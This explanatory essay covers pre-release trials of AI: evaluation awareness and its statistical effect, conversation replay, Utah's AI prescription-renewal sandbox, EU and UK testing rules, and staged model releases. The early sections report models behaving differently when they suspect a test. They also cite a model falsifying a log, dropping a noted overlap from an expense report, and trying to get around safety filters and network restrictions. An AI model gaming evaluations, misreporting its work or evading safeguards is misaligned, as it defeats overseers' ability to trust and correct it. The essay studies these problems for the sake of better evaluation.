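After a clean trial, the company would apply the rule of three and conclude that the failure rate was below 0.3%, which means at most 30 false claims in the next 10,000 cases. It should expect about 100. Only 100 of the 1,000 trial cases could have revealed the fault, and 100 clean cases support a bound of just 3%. If a model recognises a share *r* of the cases and behaves well in all of them, the bound after *n* clean cases is

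3/[*n*(1 − *r*)].

To show that the rate is below 1%, the company would normally need 300 clean cases. It needs 3,000 if the agent recognises 90% of cases as trials, and 30,000 if it recognises 99%. If the agent recognises every case, no number is enough.

The company is unlikely to know *r*, and even an accurate average could mislead it, because the cases that tempt an agent to cheat may also be the ones that look most like tests. If the agent recognises all of those and misses only routine cases, the trial will reveal no cheating, even though *r* is still 90%.

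The example also assumes that the agent never suspects a test in real use. If it had the same suspicions equally often in both settings, the trial would give the right rate. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, makes this point about suspicions that come from the task itself. A strange request may look like a test in either setting. The trial gives the wrong rate when its setting adds suspicion that real use would not.

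### Can a model tell the difference?

A model may write in its reasoning that it is probably in a test. It may also process tests and real cases differently without mentioning it, or change its behaviour because of that difference. Researchers have to measure these three things separately, because a model can do one without the others.

The best-known figures on how often a model's written reasoning mentions being tested come from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. In September 2025 they reported that these mentions had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental part of the training of OpenAI's model o3. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) explains the measurement. The training used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, and came before any safety training. The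 researchers ran successive versions of the model through alignment tests, scenarios that give it an opportunity to deceive someone or break a rule, and counted the runs in which its reasoning mentioned being in such a test. The model had not trained on such scenarios, and in tests of ability the figure stayed at zero.

Later figures are higher, though they come from different tests and don't form a single trend. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested in 26.8% of runs on a set of scheming tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the figure for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training.

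A low rate of written reasoning about graders is harder to interpret than a high one. In one scenario that tempts o3 to falsify a log, reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7% between the end of the experimental training and release, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its reasoning about graders. OpenAI was still working on a way to distinguish these explanations. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on another language model, compares written mentions in tests with those in real traffic, but it also warns that a lack of mentions isn't evidence that the model is unaware of being tested.

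When a model doesn't say whether it thinks it is being tested, researchers can ask it directly. Li and colleagues showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. The newest model in each commercial family did best. Because the models were prompted, these scores may overstate how often a model would consider the question on its own. The scores also depend on the transcripts. Among the real conversations, which model had written the transcript explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like it seemed.

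Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the AI Security Institute found a wide gap between what the model mentioned and what it could detect. The model mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.8% of runs. But when the institute asked it to tell real data from synthetic copies, in pairs, it was right 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Opus 4.7, an earlier model, was right 72% of the time. If a company used 9.8% as its estimate of *r*, it would raise its bound after 1,000 clean cases only from 0.3% to 0.33%. If the true figure were 90%, the bound should be 3%.

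A third approach is to examine a model's internal activity. Anthropic did this with a tool that translates the activity into short descriptions. It applied the tool to an early version of Opus 5 that was auditing expenses, in a task that never mentioned grading. The model found that two rules counted the same receipt twice, and wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap. The tool's descriptions at that point included "maybe the grader is lenient". The final report contained the double-counted total and no note. Anthropic chose this example from transcripts its monitors had already flagged, and the example doesn't prove that the idea of a grader caused the omission.

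*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared internal and written signs that a model recognizes a test, using six models whose internals can be inspected. In every model, the internal signal separated tests from real prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 at the model's best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty test contained no written sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers contained one.

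These internal signals may reflect something simpler than awareness. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* finds that the signals respond overwhelmingly to the structured layout of standard tests and don't carry over to free-form prompts. This is a good reason not to credit a model with a general concept of being tested. A model that behaves differently whenever it sees an exam layout will still give misleading trial results, though the layout is easy to change.

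### Does its conduct depend on the difference?

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mention being tested also tend to refuse harmful requests more often. But a suspicious request could cause both the mention and the refusal. Researchers can check whether awareness of being tested affects behaviour by using steering, which means altering the model's internal signal for that awareness and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

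Heidari and colleagues used 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an evaluator. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, and averaged the differences:

*v* = (1/16) Σ [*a*(real user) − *a*(evaluator)].

Adding a multiple of *v* to the activations while the model writes steers it towards treating the situation as real, and subtracting it steers the model the other way. In three of the four models steered, steering towards "evaluator" increased written mentions of testing as predicted, though by very different amounts. But strong steering made one model return empty answers, so a change in behaviour may come from general damage to the model.

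Experiments on whether models behave differently when they detect a test have produced mixed results. *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi's review of Anthropic's system card for that model, quotes the company's finding that suppressing the model's internal signal of being tested modestly increased some misbehaviour, especially cooperation with misuse, and had limited effects on other behaviour. All Things How reports a larger increase in deception for Opus 4.7 but gives no figure. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic described the effects of evaluation awareness so far as "only modest". In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) steered several open models and found that the size and even the direction of the effect varied.

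Other researchers have edited models' written reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes one study in which adding or removing remarks about testing changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which it had at most small effects on open models' answers. It also describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to add labels called type hints to its code in tests but not in real use, so they knew what behaviour steering should reveal. Steering the model towards "real use" made it add type hints less often. This shows that steering can expose test-dependent behaviour, at least when somebody has deliberately trained it into the model.

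An easier method is to tell the model that it is in a test. In November 2026, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reported trying this with two versions of Anthropic's Fable in a scenario that tempted them to cheat. Adding a line that said the scenario was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and the comparison used a single scenario, so the result is tentative. If it holds up, a developer can't assume that being told about a test will change a new version's behaviour as little as it changed the last one's.

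In a larger experiment, Ray, Srivastava and their colleagues gave ten models everyday dilemmas, with a rule to follow and a hint about whether anyone might monitor the answers. Fadelli reports in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* that the models followed the rule more often when the hint suggested monitoring, by about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model. This is clear evidence that such hints can change how models behave. But the hints were explicit, and a well-designed trial would not give them.

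### When the difference is dangerous

The most serious possibility is that a model behaves well because it recognises a test. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception could appear benign in evaluations and act differently after release. The support agent in the example could do the same without any plan to deceive, if it had learned that checking orders matters when somebody is grading the answer. The company would then release it on the same misleading evidence.

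Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar cases from real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test runs and in 5% to 24% of the real cases.

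The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered most. When a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its input, it succeeded 22.8% of the time, presumably because it took the warnings for an attack. Hsu and Arnesen acknowledge that they could only roughly match test cases to real ones.

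As with careless participants, an error in this direction is safer. But a developer can't correct for it with a standard adjustment, because the gap varied more than threefold among models from one company. Developers also need to know whether recognising a test makes behaviour better or worse, not only that it has an effect. In its card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that internal signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card gives little indication of whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been.

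Suppressing a model's suspicion that it is being tested could also make the model look more dangerous than it is. Anthropic suggested that Opus 4.6 might use this suspicion to spot attempts at misuse. If so, the suspicion would protect real users too, and a developer who suppressed it during a trial would see more misbehaviour than real use would produce.

### The clues each trial leaves

| Kind of trial | What could give it away | How to reduce the clues |
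|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test | Exam-style questions, invented people, an oddly empty computer | Build the test from real tasks and files |
| Shadow trial | Actions that have no effect, such as a reservation nobody makes | Choose tasks that only need read access |
| Replayed conversation | Earlier replies in another model's style, inconsistent results from tools | Use recent conversations and recorded tool results |
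| Live trial with penalties waived | Instructions or messages that mention the trial | Tell the participants but leave it out of the model's input |
| Canary release | Unusual approval steps or spending limits | Keep the same limits after the trial, at least at first |

Williams and colleagues measured part of this range by asking GPT-5.2 to classify complete transcripts. It classified 98.9% to 100% of ordinary tests as evaluations, often because of obvious cues such as a request for a file named solution.py. It also classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed conversations as evaluations. Many of those real conversations came from users who were informally testing the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

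### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues replay a conversation by taking a real exchange between a user and an older model and cutting it off after one of the user's messages. The new model writes the next reply, which no user sees. Another model grades the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about using a tool. Developers can treat the resulting rates as forecasts and check them after release. The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases.

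Replay was good at predicting large changes. Where the rate of a kind of misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay got the direction right in 12 of 13 comparable cases, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts got seven right. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, though some correlation would be expected anyway because common kinds of misbehaviour tend to stay common. For GPT-5.4, replay was no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model, but it was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories that had changed substantially.

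The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live service. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold without those differences.

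The similar recognition figures for replayed and real conversations are encouraging, but they come from GPT-5.2 continuing its own conversations. Before a release, a new model would have to continue an old model's conversations. Li and colleagues found that replacing up to nine of the latest messages didn't remove traces of the model that wrote the original. A more capable model might learn to treat those traces as a sign of a test, though they aren't necessarily one.

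Agents that use tools are harder to test in this way. A faithful replay needs the files, websites and accounts as they were at the time, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the trial is meant to predict. OpenAI had another model imitate the tools for 120,000 of its employees' programming sessions. The imitator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that date, past tool results and read-only versions of network services. When GPT-5.4 tried to pick the real session from each pair, it chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. However, the researchers had tuned the imitation against GPT-5.4, and a stronger model may notice more. Opus 5's 95% on synthetic copies is a reason for caution, although it comes from a different set of data.

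Replay also raises a privacy problem, because people's conversations may contain medical or financial details and developers reuse them for a purpose the users probably didn't have in mind. Williams and colleagues automatically removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who allowed their data to be used to improve models. They also left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attachments, so their forecasts are less informative about those uses.

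Outside evaluators usually can't obtain recent private data. When the researchers instead used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for the private data. That is accurate enough for a rough independent check on a developer's claims, at least for chat.

Replaying old conversations is still likely to miss very rare harms. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Old conversations also can't show what users will do with an ability that the old model lacked.

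### Small live releases

The cases in a small live release are real, so they contain no artificial clues. If the company gives its support agent 1,000 real cases, the fault will almost certainly occur, but about ten customers will receive a false assurance. Staff would need to compare the agent's claims with the record of what it did to notice the fault, because a customer whose order turns out to be fine may never learn that nobody checked it.

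When Anthropic monitored live use of Opus 5 by its own staff, it found occasional attempts by the model to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to gain illegitimate access to a service, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. In these cases, the model was trying to finish the user's task. The figure is valuable because it comes from real work, but it leaves out anything the monitoring missed.

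Releasing a model live doesn't hide the monitoring from it. OpenAI's post on o3 describes a model that behaves well only where it expects someone to check. If a customer has asked the developer not to keep records, such a model might infer that nobody is watching and act differently. The developer wouldn't see this behavior in the records it keeps from other customers, and would have little else to inspect. It could ask a few volunteers to use the no-records version and, with their consent, log the model's actions, provided that nothing in the model's input reveals the logging.

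## Trials of AI under relaxed legal rules

Some trials of AI would be illegal under the usual rules. In Utah, only licensed professionals may renew prescriptions, so Doctronic, a health technology company, needed the state to agree not to punish it for testing AI on this job. The state agreed in October 2025 and announced the trial on 6 January 2026.

A patient who needs a renewal verifies their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic's AI checks the details against Surescripts, a network that records which medicines pharmacies have dispensed. The patient then answers questions about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent changes in health. If the answers fit its guidelines, the AI recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new treatment or change a dose. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, according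 to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

### What Utah agreed not to enforce

The terms appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite its title. The state's Division of Professional Licensing, which disciplines doctors, agreed not to enforce:

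- the ban on unlicensed practice, when Doctronic's AI renews a prescription under the agreed plan
- parts of the telehealth rules, including the duty to give patients access to their medical records from the service
- rules on professional conduct, for a doctor whose only part in a renewal is to be its named prescriber and who never deals with the patient.

Doctronic loses this protection if it breaks the terms, and the state can end the agreement at any time for any reason. Laws on privacy, data security and disclosure still apply. Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with AI and how to complain to the state, and patients can ask for a doctor at any point. The agreement lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more.

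Utah can't waive federal law, and the agreement includes no such waiver. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that, technically, neither state nor federal law lets AI programs handle prescriptions, but that the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. The trial therefore depends partly on restraint by the FDA, which didn't sign the agreement.

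### Which drugs the AI can renew

The trial covers about 190 common drugs, including birth control and treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026), the list excluded controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

The last exclusion is doubtful. The same memo proposed laboratory tests for patients on three drugs that were on the list. Patients taking the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban would need current results on file before a renewal, and those taking the diuretic chlorthalidone would need a blood test within 30 days of their first renewal. The memo also proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. By November, the state had dropped two drugs, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts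 Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

The state used the exclusions to justify a fairly weak rule about health records. Surescripts can show that a patient collected a drug, but not that their kidneys have since begun to fail. The memo rejected requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's full record or arrange a free video appointment, because about 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider and the requirement could exclude the people who might benefit most. It instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to choose one of the two, and record the reason if they refuse. This compromise is reasonable for hay fever tablets, but less so for a blood thinner.

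### From checking every renewal to checking a sample

The agreement removes the doctor in three phases.

| Phase | Cases | When a doctor checks the AI's decision |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Before the renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Afterwards, in every case |
| Three | Everyone after that | Afterwards, for 5–10% of renewals each month |

The agreement twice sets the limit on doctors' checks at "the first 250 patients", with no separate limit for each class of medication. Becker's Hospital Review, citing Politico, reported instead that doctors would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class. The agreement allows the state to amend the plan in writing, but unless the state has done so, the limit is 250 patients in total.

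The drug list has at least nine classes, so the other version would require at least 2,250 checked renewals. With 250 patients and about 190 drugs, some drugs may not come up. If ten of those patients use eye drops and the AI makes no serious mistake with any of them, the 95% upper bound on its error rate for eye drops is still 26%.

The agreement also lacks a proper stage gate. It lists what Doctronic must measure in phase one, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but gives no pass mark. In April the state said Doctronic would have to show "consistent safety" before phase two, without saying what rate of agreement or error would be good enough. The state can therefore keep the trial in phase one for longer than 250 patients, but it can also let a mediocre result through.

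By phase three, doctors would miss most individual errors. If the AI issues 1,000 renewals in a month and three are dangerous, a random 10% sample has about a 27% chance of including at least one of them, and a 5% sample has about a 14% chance. Such a sample can still reveal a common fault, but it does little to protect patients from a rare one.

### The first five months

Utah published results in May. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. The table applies the published percentages to 1,000 requests.

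| The AI's answer | Requests | The doctor agreed | The doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | 655 (91%) | 65 wanted more information, such as a laboratory result |
| Pass to a doctor | 280 | 193 (69%) | 87 thought the AI was too cautious |

Doctronic's own doctors made these judgements, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget gives the number of cases, so the precision of the 91% figure is unclear. The plausible range would be about 84% to 95% if the figure came from 100 recommended renewals, and about 89% to 93% if it came from 1,000.

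When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case and usually thought the request unnecessary. The state reported that at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The second review could only raise the approval rate from the first doctor's 91%, because cases the first doctor had approved were not reviewed again. A second doctor might have objected to some of those too. Even by the state's count, both doctors wanted more information before about 3% of the renewals that the AI recommended. Without a doctor's review, those renewals would have gone straight to the pharmacy.

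Earlier, about three months into the trial, the state reported no serious safety incidents. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, Doctronic had rated the risk in each case of disagreement, and rated none higher than "minor-to-moderate". An outside team tried to trick the system and found possible weaknesses, though the state said hard limits stopped the system from dispensing controlled drugs. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had left most measurements of them for later phases.

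The Stanford law professor Michelle Mello pointed out in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) that the state had no plans for an independent evaluation when the trial began. The state has since commissioned one, which the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical licensing board, lists as begun but without findings. The trial doesn't seem to have left phase one. In October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a doctor still had to approve every renewal.

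### The licensing board's objection

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the trial immediately. The Board, which advises the state on licensing doctors, said it had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. It argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, in which a doctor may notice a side effect or find that a drug no longer works. Patients who renew without an assessment could stay on a poor treatment for months or years.

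The next day, the state refused to suspend the trial. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that it included many of their suggestions. The main reason it gave for the refusal was that a licensed doctor was checking every renewal, so the programme was "already operating safely at the standard of care".

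That is a good reason to let phase one continue, but it doesn't answer the objection to the later phases, which remove the safeguard it relies on. The Board's complaint about consultation also had merit. Doctronic had said in its own proposal that the trial would give the state medical board a chance to learn from experience and write suitable policies, which would be hard if the board wasn't told about the trial.

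The state has since set up a joint working group with the Board, and a newer trial suggests the complaint had some effect. Nolla Health's AI began prescribing acne creams and gels in Utah on 5 October. HealthDay reports that Nolla met the Board before the state approved its trial, and that a doctor chosen by the Board will oversee reviews of the AI's prescriptions. Doctors check prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance, review those for the next 400 weekly, and then check at least 10% once a month. Unlike Doctronic's AI, Nolla's can start a treatment, but a bad reaction to an acne cream is usually much milder than a bleed caused by a blood thinner.

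Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes two more trials the state announced the same day, one for prescription refills and one for pelvic floor exercises. According to HealthDay, both companies need the state's written approval before they reduce human oversight. Doctronic's agreement does not explicitly require this, although the state has said it must see consistent safety first.

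### When the doctor has seen the AI's answer

The 91% agreement is useful evidence that the AI is not making wild recommendations, but it's a much weaker guide to what will happen when no doctor checks the renewal first. The American College of Physicians (2026) told the Board that agreement rates alone don't establish safety, and warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too much. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, feared that busy doctors would rubber-stamp the AI's decisions.

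If doctors check less carefully after seeing the AI's answer, they agree with it more often. Suppose the AI recommends 1,000 renewals, of which 50 are unsafe, and the doctors approve all the safe ones. If a doctor who decides before seeing the AI's answer catches 40 of the unsafe ones, but a doctor who sees it first catches only 20, the agreement rate rises from 96% to 98%.

| | Doctor decides first | Doctor sees the AI's answer first | No doctor |
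|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe renewals caught | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Unsafe renewals that reach patients | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Agreement with the AI | 96% | 98% | Not measured |

These figures are invented. Doctronic's doctors asked for more information in 9% of cases, so they didn't approve everything, but we can't tell from the published rate how many unsafe renewals they missed.

Missing information is probably a bigger problem than deference. The doctors judged whether a renewal was appropriate based on what the AI had gathered. If a patient forgets to mention a new diagnosis and the AI doesn't ask about it, the doctor may approve the renewal just as the AI did, and their agreement will count as a success. Doctronic's risk ratings can't reveal these errors either, because they cover only the disagreements.

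According to the state's slides, doctors agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. This supports the claim that the AI handles typical cases about as well as a doctor working from the same information. But doctors make different mistakes, and one who overlooks a drug interaction affects only their own patients. If the AI overlooks it, the error can repeat for every patient of the service who takes that drug.

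The state's strongest argument is that an AI that misses some problems could still be safer than the present system. Its May memo notes that ordinary clinics often approve renewals in batches, with little review of recent test results. Utah's pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. Patients who can't get a renewal may stop taking a drug they need, and the memo cites an estimate that links failure to take medicines as prescribed to about 125,000 American deaths a year. However, the state also accepts in the memo that a pharmacist may know the patient, and that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which this trial targets. The state would have to measure how patients fare under both systems to establish which is safer.

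The state could collect much better evidence while doctors still check everything. For a random sample of patients, a doctor could take a separate history, consult the full medical record and decide before seeing the AI's answer. The state could also slip in invented patients with known dangers, such as a woman who has become pregnant while taking a drug that could harm the baby, and count how many the AI and the doctors catch. A few months later, it could check whether patients had ended up in hospital or whether another doctor had stopped the drug. An independent reviewer who only reread the AI's conversations would miss the same facts as Doctronic's doctors.

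Doctronic may also change the system between phases. Adam Oskowitz, one of its chief executives, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals where doctors had found it too cautious. The version that works without prior approval could then be less cautious than the one doctors checked. The agreement counts patients across all versions of the model, so it doesn't require Doctronic to restart the count after a change.

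### Who pays when a patient comes to harm

The waiver protects Doctronic and its doctors from the licensing regulator, but patients harmed by the AI can still sue Doctronic, at least on paper, because the agreement preserves all their legal remedies. The agreement also requires Doctronic to cover claims arising from the trial against the two state agencies that allowed it.

Doctronic's terms of service made this less certain. In its May memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy found a clause under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms also stated that the service created no doctor-patient relationship, and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, a patient would need more than 50 renewals in six months to raise the cap. If the AI renewed a blood thinner for someone who had begun to bleed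 internally, and treatment cost $30,000, a court that upheld the cap would limit the patient's compensation to $200.

The state proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the trial. Its slides later listed changes to the terms "to clarify liability" among the trial's improvements. Doctronic also has malpractice insurance for the AI. But such insurance normally pays only if the company is liable, so it would be of little use to a patient whose claim failed because of a disclaimer. Courts have not yet decided whether a company in Doctronic's position has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription, as Mello said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026).

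A right to sue also doesn't fully replace a regulator. The licensing division can act against a careless doctor before anyone is hurt, whereas a patient has to suffer harm, realise what caused it and prove it. Someone whose blood pressure tablets slowly stop working may blame their age. Public Citizen warned that patients might struggle to obtain the records they need, and the waiver removes the usual duty to give them access. Doctronic must log each of the AI's decisions for review, but the log would help a patient only if a court or regulator made the company produce it.

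The law that created Utah's scheme also allows agreements to include restitution to users, according to National Law Review, which is another way to protect patients. The Doctronic agreement sets up no such payment. If the state had required a fund that compensated patients without proof of fault, Doctronic could have kept its protection from the regulator while patients carried less of the risk.

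### The EU's rules for sandboxes and real-world tests

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) addresses the same problem through general rules instead of separate agreements with companies. Article 57 covers regulatory sandboxes, in which a developer builds or tests an AI system under a plan agreed with a national authority. The test may take place in real-world conditions.

A developer that follows the plan, keeps to the conditions and follows the authority's guidance in good faith will not receive an administrative fine for breaching the Act. The protection extends to other laws only if the authorities responsible for them helped supervise the system and gave guidance on compliance. The developer remains liable for any damage the test causes to third parties. If the test reveals a serious risk that nobody can adequately reduce, the authority can suspend or end the test. Article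 58 requires a time limit suited to the project's size and complexity, and the authority can extend that limit.

Article 60 allows developers to test certain high-risk systems on real people outside a sandbox, before the systems go on the market. These include AI for choosing job applicants, marking exams and deciding who gets credit. The article gives no protection from fines, and the developer remains liable for damage. Its conditions are more specific than those for a sandbox:

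- **Approval.** The developer submits a testing plan to the national authority. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the developer may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence.
- **Time.** The test can last up to six months, and the developer can extend it by up to six more if it notifies the authority and explains why.
- **Consent.** People must give informed consent before they take part. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask the developer to delete their data. Police tests can go ahead without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but then the test must not affect people negatively.
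- **Reversal.** It must be possible to effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

The reversal requirement turns one of the four basic ways of limiting harm into a legal condition. If an employer's AI rejects a candidate, a manager can reverse the decision that day, but not once somebody else has the job. A developer that takes the condition seriously would therefore have to delay the effects of each decision until a person has had time to review it.

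If Utah had a rule like this, phase one of the Doctronic trial would easily satisfy it, because a doctor can reject a renewal before the pharmacy sees it. Phase two would be harder to justify, because a doctor who finds a mistake a few days later can cancel the prescription and phone the patient, but can't undo the doses already taken.

As with Medicare's volunteer testers, the people who consent may not be typical. Applicants who fear that an AI will treat them unfairly are more likely to refuse, so the test may miss the people for whom the AI works worst. Others may agree only because they fear annoying the employer. The developer could reduce both problems by offering an equally good way to apply without AI and comparing the people who choose each option.

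### The UK's AI Live Testing

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British banks, insurers and investment firms, offers companies advice instead of a general waiver. It proposed AI Live Testing in April 2025 and confirmed its plans that September. Under the scheme, firms ready to use an AI system with customers can test it while discussing risks, safeguards and monitoring with the FCA's staff and technical advisers.

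Joining the scheme doesn't by itself exempt a firm from the FCA's rules. The firm must still comply with the Consumer Duty, which requires it to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Its senior managers remain accountable for the areas they manage, and a customer who loses money because of the AI can complain in the usual way.

| | Rules relaxed | Responsibility for harm | Time limit | Can someone reverse the output? |
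|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's Doctronic trial | Licensing, and some telehealth and conduct rules | Patients can sue Doctronic, though its terms tried to limit this | 12 months, plus up to 12 | Yes in phase one, but only partly once patients have taken the drug |
| EU sandbox (Article 57) | Fines, if the developer follows the plan and guidance | The developer | Set for each project | Depends on the plan |
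| EU real-world test (Article 60) | None of the fines, but the test can precede market approval | The developer | Six months, plus up to six | The law requires it |
| AI Live Testing | None automatically | The firm, under the usual rules | None in law | Depends on the firm's design |

In December 2025, the FCA named the first firms to take part, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The announcement contained no error rates or customer outcomes because testing had barely begun. Outsiders could examine Utah's figures after five months, although those figures have serious weaknesses.

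A bank in AI Live Testing still faces the usual penalties, so it has the same reason to hide its mistakes as an ambulance company that faces fines. A narrow waiver could help here too, with the FCA promising not to fine firms for errors if they report them promptly, fix them and compensate the customers.

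## Staged release of advanced AI models, and trials that caused real harm

The trials in Utah and Britain involve products built for particular jobs. Developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models also release them in stages, although nobody can list in advance everything people will use them for. The stages limit who can use a model and which of its abilities are available.

OpenAI made this approach well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a program that continues whatever text a user supplies. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so in February it published only the smallest of four versions. It published two larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave researchers time to study how to detect machine-written text, but OpenAI couldn't control how long it lasted.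 In August, two computer scientists from Brown University published their own copy of the full-size model.

At each stage of the GPT-2 release, OpenAI put another model file on the internet that it could not take back. OpenAI and Anthropic now keep their leading models on computers they control and let customers send requests to the models, so the companies can restrict or withdraw access later.

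### How developers stage a release now

| Stage | Who uses the model | What the stage can reveal | What the developer can't take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff | How the model behaves on long, real tasks | Anything the model has sent outside |
| Selected organisations | Approved testers and security teams | What its most dangerous abilities can do with real software | What those users have learned |
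| General access with restricted functions | Customers | Attempts at misuse, and how often safeguards block honest work | Harm that customers have already done with it |
| Wider access to the restricted functions | Vetted customers | Whether the vetting keeps attackers out | Attacks by anyone who slipped through |

Anthropic used the second stage for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla used Mythos to find and patch more than 270 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. Selective access gave Mozilla a chance to repair its software before attackers had a similar tool, and it tested the model on a real product rather than an exercise with a known answer. But unauthorised users also gained access to the model, helped by information from a data breach.

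GPT-6 Astra went through more stages. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety rules. A model is at this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI tightened its controls before it was certain. This was sensible, because waiting for proof could have meant working with a dangerous model under the old controls.

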